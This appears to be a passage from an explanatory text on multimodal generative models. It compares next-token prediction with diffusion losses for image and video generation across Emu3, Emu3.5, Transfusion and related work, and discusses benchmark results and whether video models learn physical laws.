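Emu3 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens. Each token is one of 32,768 entries in a codebook. The raw pixels take up about 6.3 million bits and the tokens about 61,000, so the tokeniser has to discard some detail. It is trained separately from the transformer, with different losses that penalise differences between the original picture and the reconstruction, and favour reconstructions that a second network can't distinguish from real pictures.

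The parts of a picture have no natural order, unlike words or game moves. Emu3 goes through the grid of image tokens row by row, from left to right. The next token is usually the area to the right, but at the end of a row it is the leftmost area of the row below. The area directly below a token comes about 64 positions later. Video has a natural order in time, but this doesn't determine the order within a frame.

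The order in which image tokens are predicted makes no difference to a perfect predictor, but a real network may learn some orders more easily, as the star-graph networks did with the reversed path. If someone asks for a girl flying a kite, a model that generates the image row by row from top to bottom has to place the kite before it has drawn the girl. Some newer models predict a coarse version of the whole picture first and then finer ones, much as FAST predicts the broad shape of a movement before its details.

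The tokeniser also affects what the loss means. A model that gives every token in Emu3's codebook equal probability has a loss of 10.4 nats per token. With a codebook four times as large, the loss would be 11.8. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) recommends comparing tokenisers by the loss on captions rather than on image tokens, because the text tokens stay the same. It also finds that a tokeniser can reconstruct pictures well and still produce tokens that are hard to predict.

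### Emu3: one loss for text, images and video

Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 billion parameters from random weights. Most of its image data puts the caption before the picture, which teaches the model to generate images from descriptions, while the rest puts the caption after, which teaches it to describe images. The loss is cross-entropy on both text and vision tokens, but each vision token counts half as much as a text token. Without this weighting, the thousands of tokens in each picture could dominate training.

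Emu3 handles video in the same way, using 4,096 tokens for every four frames of 512 by 512 pixels. Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second take 122,880 tokens, which just fits in its context window of 131,072.

After pretraining, the team made one version for generating pictures and another for answering questions about them. They trained the first further on high-quality pictures, with only the vision tokens in the loss, and then on people's choices between pairs of its pictures. The second had a training stage in which only text counted towards the loss, as in an ordinary vision-language model.

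Three people judged each model's pictures for 100 prompts and rated Emu3 above SDXL, a well-known diffusion model, and about level with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. For video, Wang and colleagues compared Emu3 with 13 diffusion models on the VBench benchmark. Emu3 came fifth with 80.96, behind systems such as Kling (81.85) and Gen-3 (82.32). Its videos had the most movement, but it scored lowest on showing the requested human actions.

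The question-answering version of Emu3 had a higher average over twelve tests than LLaVA-1.6, which combines a pretrained image encoder with a pretrained language model. Emu3 did much better at reading text in pictures, scoring 687 against 532 on OCRBench, but worse on the general test MMBench, scoring 58.5 against 67.4.

The paper concludes that diffusion is unnecessary, and its results show that a next-token loss can train a transformer to generate images and video about as well as many diffusion models of 2024. Its subtitle, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", goes too far, because the tokeniser needed other losses and the image generator also learned from human preferences. Training on preferences made people like the pictures more, while an automatic measure of realism got worse, from 12.8 to 19.3 (lower is better).

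### Emu3.5 and its other losses

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a 34-billion-parameter successor trained on about 13 trillion tokens, most of them from 63 million internet videos and their transcripts. The team kept an average of one frame every 3.7 seconds and trained the model to predict the frames and the words between them.

Emu3.5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's image model of the time, on most of the published image tests. The table also includes Qwen-Image, an open diffusion model. The last row uses its editing version.

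| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality, English prompts (OneIG) | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| General quality, Chinese prompts (OneIG) | 0.529 | 0.337 | 0.548 |
| Long English text in a picture (LongText-Bench) | 0.976 | 0.869 | 0.943 |
| Several pieces of text in a picture (CVTG-2K) | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.829 |
| Editing a picture (ImgEdit) | 4.41 | 4.28 | 4.35 |

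Emu3.5's scores can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone, because they were measured after reinforcement learning. The rewards covered how attractive the pictures were, how well they matched the prompt and whether the text in them was correct. Emu3.5 had some of its clearest leads in text accuracy, but its pictures tied for the least varied among the 15 models tested on English prompts. Reinforcement learning may have reduced the variety, though the tokeniser or the later training examples could also be responsible.

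Emu3.5 also uses diffusion. To make a continuous video, the transformer generates keyframes and a separate diffusion model fills in the frames between them. If a ball bounces twice between two keyframes, the diffusion model has to generate both bounces. For still pictures, the team briefly retrained the transformer to refine all of a picture's tokens together over several rounds. This made generation about 20 times faster, since a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has roughly 4,000 tokens, which the original transformer generated one at a time. Most of the faster version's training was still next-token prediction.

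### Transfusion: tokens and diffusion at the same compute

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, compared the two methods much more directly. They trained one transformer to predict text tokens and to remove noise from images, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Here x_t is the image after adding noise ε, t sets the amount of noise, c is the surrounding text, and λ is 5. The image stays a grid of continuous vectors, so the model needs no codebook. When the model generates a marker for the start of an image, it switches to diffusion, removes the noise in 250 steps, and then returns to writing text.

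The Transfusion paper compares its models with ones built in the style of Chameleon, an earlier Meta system that represents images as tokens and is trained to predict all tokens with a cross-entropy loss. Both kinds of model had the same number of parameters, data and compute. The table shows the results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The last column gives the share of the Chameleon-style model's compute that Transfusion needed to reach the same score.

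| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon-style | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image realism, FID (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
| Match between image and prompt, CLIP | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |
| Image captions, CIDEr | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Language tasks, accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 59.1 | 60% |

FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the losses behind the two text scores differ by about 0.09 nats per token.

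Transfusion did better than Chameleon on every measure, including text, where both models had the same training objective. Zhou and colleagues used smaller models to look for the reason. A text-only model had a perplexity of 10.1 on web text, and adding image training by diffusion raised this to 10.4. The Chameleon recipe needed changes to the network and a lower learning rate to keep training stable, and these alone raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.0. Predicting image tokens then raised it to 11.8. So about half of the total increase came from the stability changes. The rest may arise because text and image tokens compete for probability in the same output, but the team did not test this.

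The loss alone can't explain the gap in image quality either. Transfusion avoids the detail lost in the codebook, and its image areas can all attend to one another, while those in a next-token model can attend only to earlier ones. When Zhou and colleagues applied that restriction to a small Transfusion model, its FID worsened from 20.3 to 61.3, even though it was still trained by diffusion. In a version with extra layers that mix neighbouring areas before and after the transformer, the same restriction raised FID only from 16.7 to 16.8.

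Finished systems don't rank neatly by training objective. The next table uses GenEval scores that Wang and colleagues collected. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects, colours and positions. They gave Emu3 and DALL-E 3 longer versions of the prompts, written by a language model.

| Model | Image loss | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Next token | 0.39 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.55 |
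| Transfusion | Diffusion | 0.63 |
| Emu3 (longer prompts) | Next token | 0.66 |
| DALL-E 3 (longer prompts) | Diffusion | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion | 0.74 |

Chameleon and Emu3 are trained with the same loss, but their scores differ more than Chameleon's and Transfusion's do. The matched experiment is good evidence that diffusion beat one way of predicting image tokens in 2024. It provides little evidence about Emu3's larger codebook, and none about how far better tokenisers could close the gap.

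### Newer experiments on mixed training

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, kept Transfusion's combination of losses but changed how the model represents images. Vectors from the image encoder SigLIP 2 led to better generated images and better answers about pictures than vectors from encoders built to reconstruct pixels. As with robot actions, changing the encoding made a large difference with the loss unchanged.

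They also found that adding plain video to the training data did not hurt text prediction, and slightly helped on one test set. Captions hurt it more, probably because they differ from ordinary web text. This suggests that learning to generate pictures doesn't have to make a model worse at language, although it did in the Chameleon-style models.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) includes both kinds of image training. Its main models generate images by flow matching, and one variant predicts codebook tokens with cross-entropy. The paper reports that text and image training help each other under similar conditions in all its variants. For example, it helps to share attention layers but give text and images separate feed-forward networks. These effects therefore probably don't depend on a next-token loss for images, though this doesn't settle which loss produces better pictures.

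Other systems combine the two methods in sequence. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a transformer first predicts 729 image tokens, and its internal vectors at those tokens then guide a diffusion model that generates the final picture. Training adds the cross-entropy and diffusion losses. Such a system can use token prediction to determine what is in the picture and diffusion to produce the fine detail.

### What video generators can do without being trained for it

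Most recent progress in video generation has come from diffusion models such as Sora and Kling, according to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025). In an example from the paper, Google's Veo 3 can generate a basketball that bounces down a flight of stairs, realistically falling, keeping its momentum and changing shape on impact.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) argues that such models can also solve problems they were not trained for, such as outlining an object or finding a way through a maze. The researchers gave Veo 3 an instruction, without further training, and it answered with an eight-second video. They also tested Veo 2, which Google released about half a year earlier, to see how quickly these abilities were improving.

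However, Veo 3 includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video generator receives it. The paper acknowledges that on some tasks the solution probably comes from this language model, and treats the two as one system. If the language model solves a puzzle and describes the answer in the new prompt, the video generator only has to illustrate it. The language model is less likely to supply the solution for tasks such as outlining an object, because an exact outline is hard to put into words.

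*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have inferred the motion or may just be following a prompt that mentions falling. A prompt that shows an apple coming loose from a branch, without mentioning the fall, would be a better test.

### Physical laws or familiar scenes

One way to test a video model's grasp of physics is to look for visible mistakes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video up to five points, one for each kind of mistake it avoids:

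- objects that move without a force acting on them
- solid objects that bend or change size for no reason
- liquids that flow unnaturally
- objects that pass through each other
- objects that float when they should fall

A video can avoid all of these mistakes and still get the physics wrong. A ball dropped from rest falls about 1.2 metres in the first half second and 4.9 metres in a full second. If a video shows the ball falling 4.9 metres at a constant 4.9 metres per second, the ball lands at the right time and never floats, but it doesn't accelerate. A judge who only looks for obvious errors could easily give the video full marks.

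It is harder still to find out whether a model has learned a general rule or reproduces the most similar scene in its training data. Suppose all the training videos show balls rolling at either 1 or 3 metres per second. A model that has learned that balls keep their speed would do no better on these videos than one that copies the nearest example. The two models would differ only on something new, such as a ball that starts at 2 metres per second. The first would keep the ball at 2, while the second might let it drift towards 1 or 3.

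Like a next-token prediction loss, a diffusion loss is an average over recorded examples, so switching to diffusion does not remove this ambiguity. The same ambiguity arose in the orbit experiments.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video generators have learned regularities that usually go with physical behaviour. Objects mostly fall, liquids flow and solid things collide, but the models do not enforce physical laws as strict constraints. This summary is sensible, though strict enforcement is a high standard. A network could use a correct law internally and still make small errors, so an occasional floating cup doesn't show that it has only memorised scenes. Testing it at unfamiliar speeds, weights and distances would be more informative.

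The survey also leaves open whether a model can learn how the world works by watching recorded video or has to act in it. A model trained only on recordings can get causes wrong, as the driving model did with the brake light.

Tong and colleagues tested a task closer to acting, in which a model receives a view of a place and a movement written as text, then generates the view after the movement. They found that this ability came mainly from general training, especially on video, and much less from recordings made for navigation. The model learned images by flow matching, so this kind of prediction doesn't require a next-token loss on images. Emu3.5, which learned images mostly by next-token prediction, can also generate successive views of a place as someone moves through it. Its team fine-tuned it for this task on 200,000 examples of walking and driving.

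### Same ability, different computation

Next-token prediction is therefore not necessary for generating images and video, or for predicting how a view changes as a camera moves. Following a written prompt does not require it either, since SDXL encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained with a different loss. The evidence is less clear for puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, because a language model may contribute to the answer in systems such as Veo 3.

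Two generators that can do the same things may still work differently. A row-by-row model has to finish each part of a picture before it continues. A diffusion model that generates a whole clip at once can adjust the early frames to fit the later ones, so it could determine where a ball lands before it determines the path. Both could produce the same convincing bounce. To find out whether they represent the ball's speed in the same way, researchers would have to intervene on the activations inside each network, as they did to test Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

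Some evidence suggests that text and image generation share computation within a single network. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept image training at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. With the added text, the models generated better images, and their diffusion loss fell even for images without a caption. The paper suggests that language training captures structure that is also useful for vision. But the models given more text also trained on up to five times as many tokens in total, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training of the shared attention layers, whatever the text was about.
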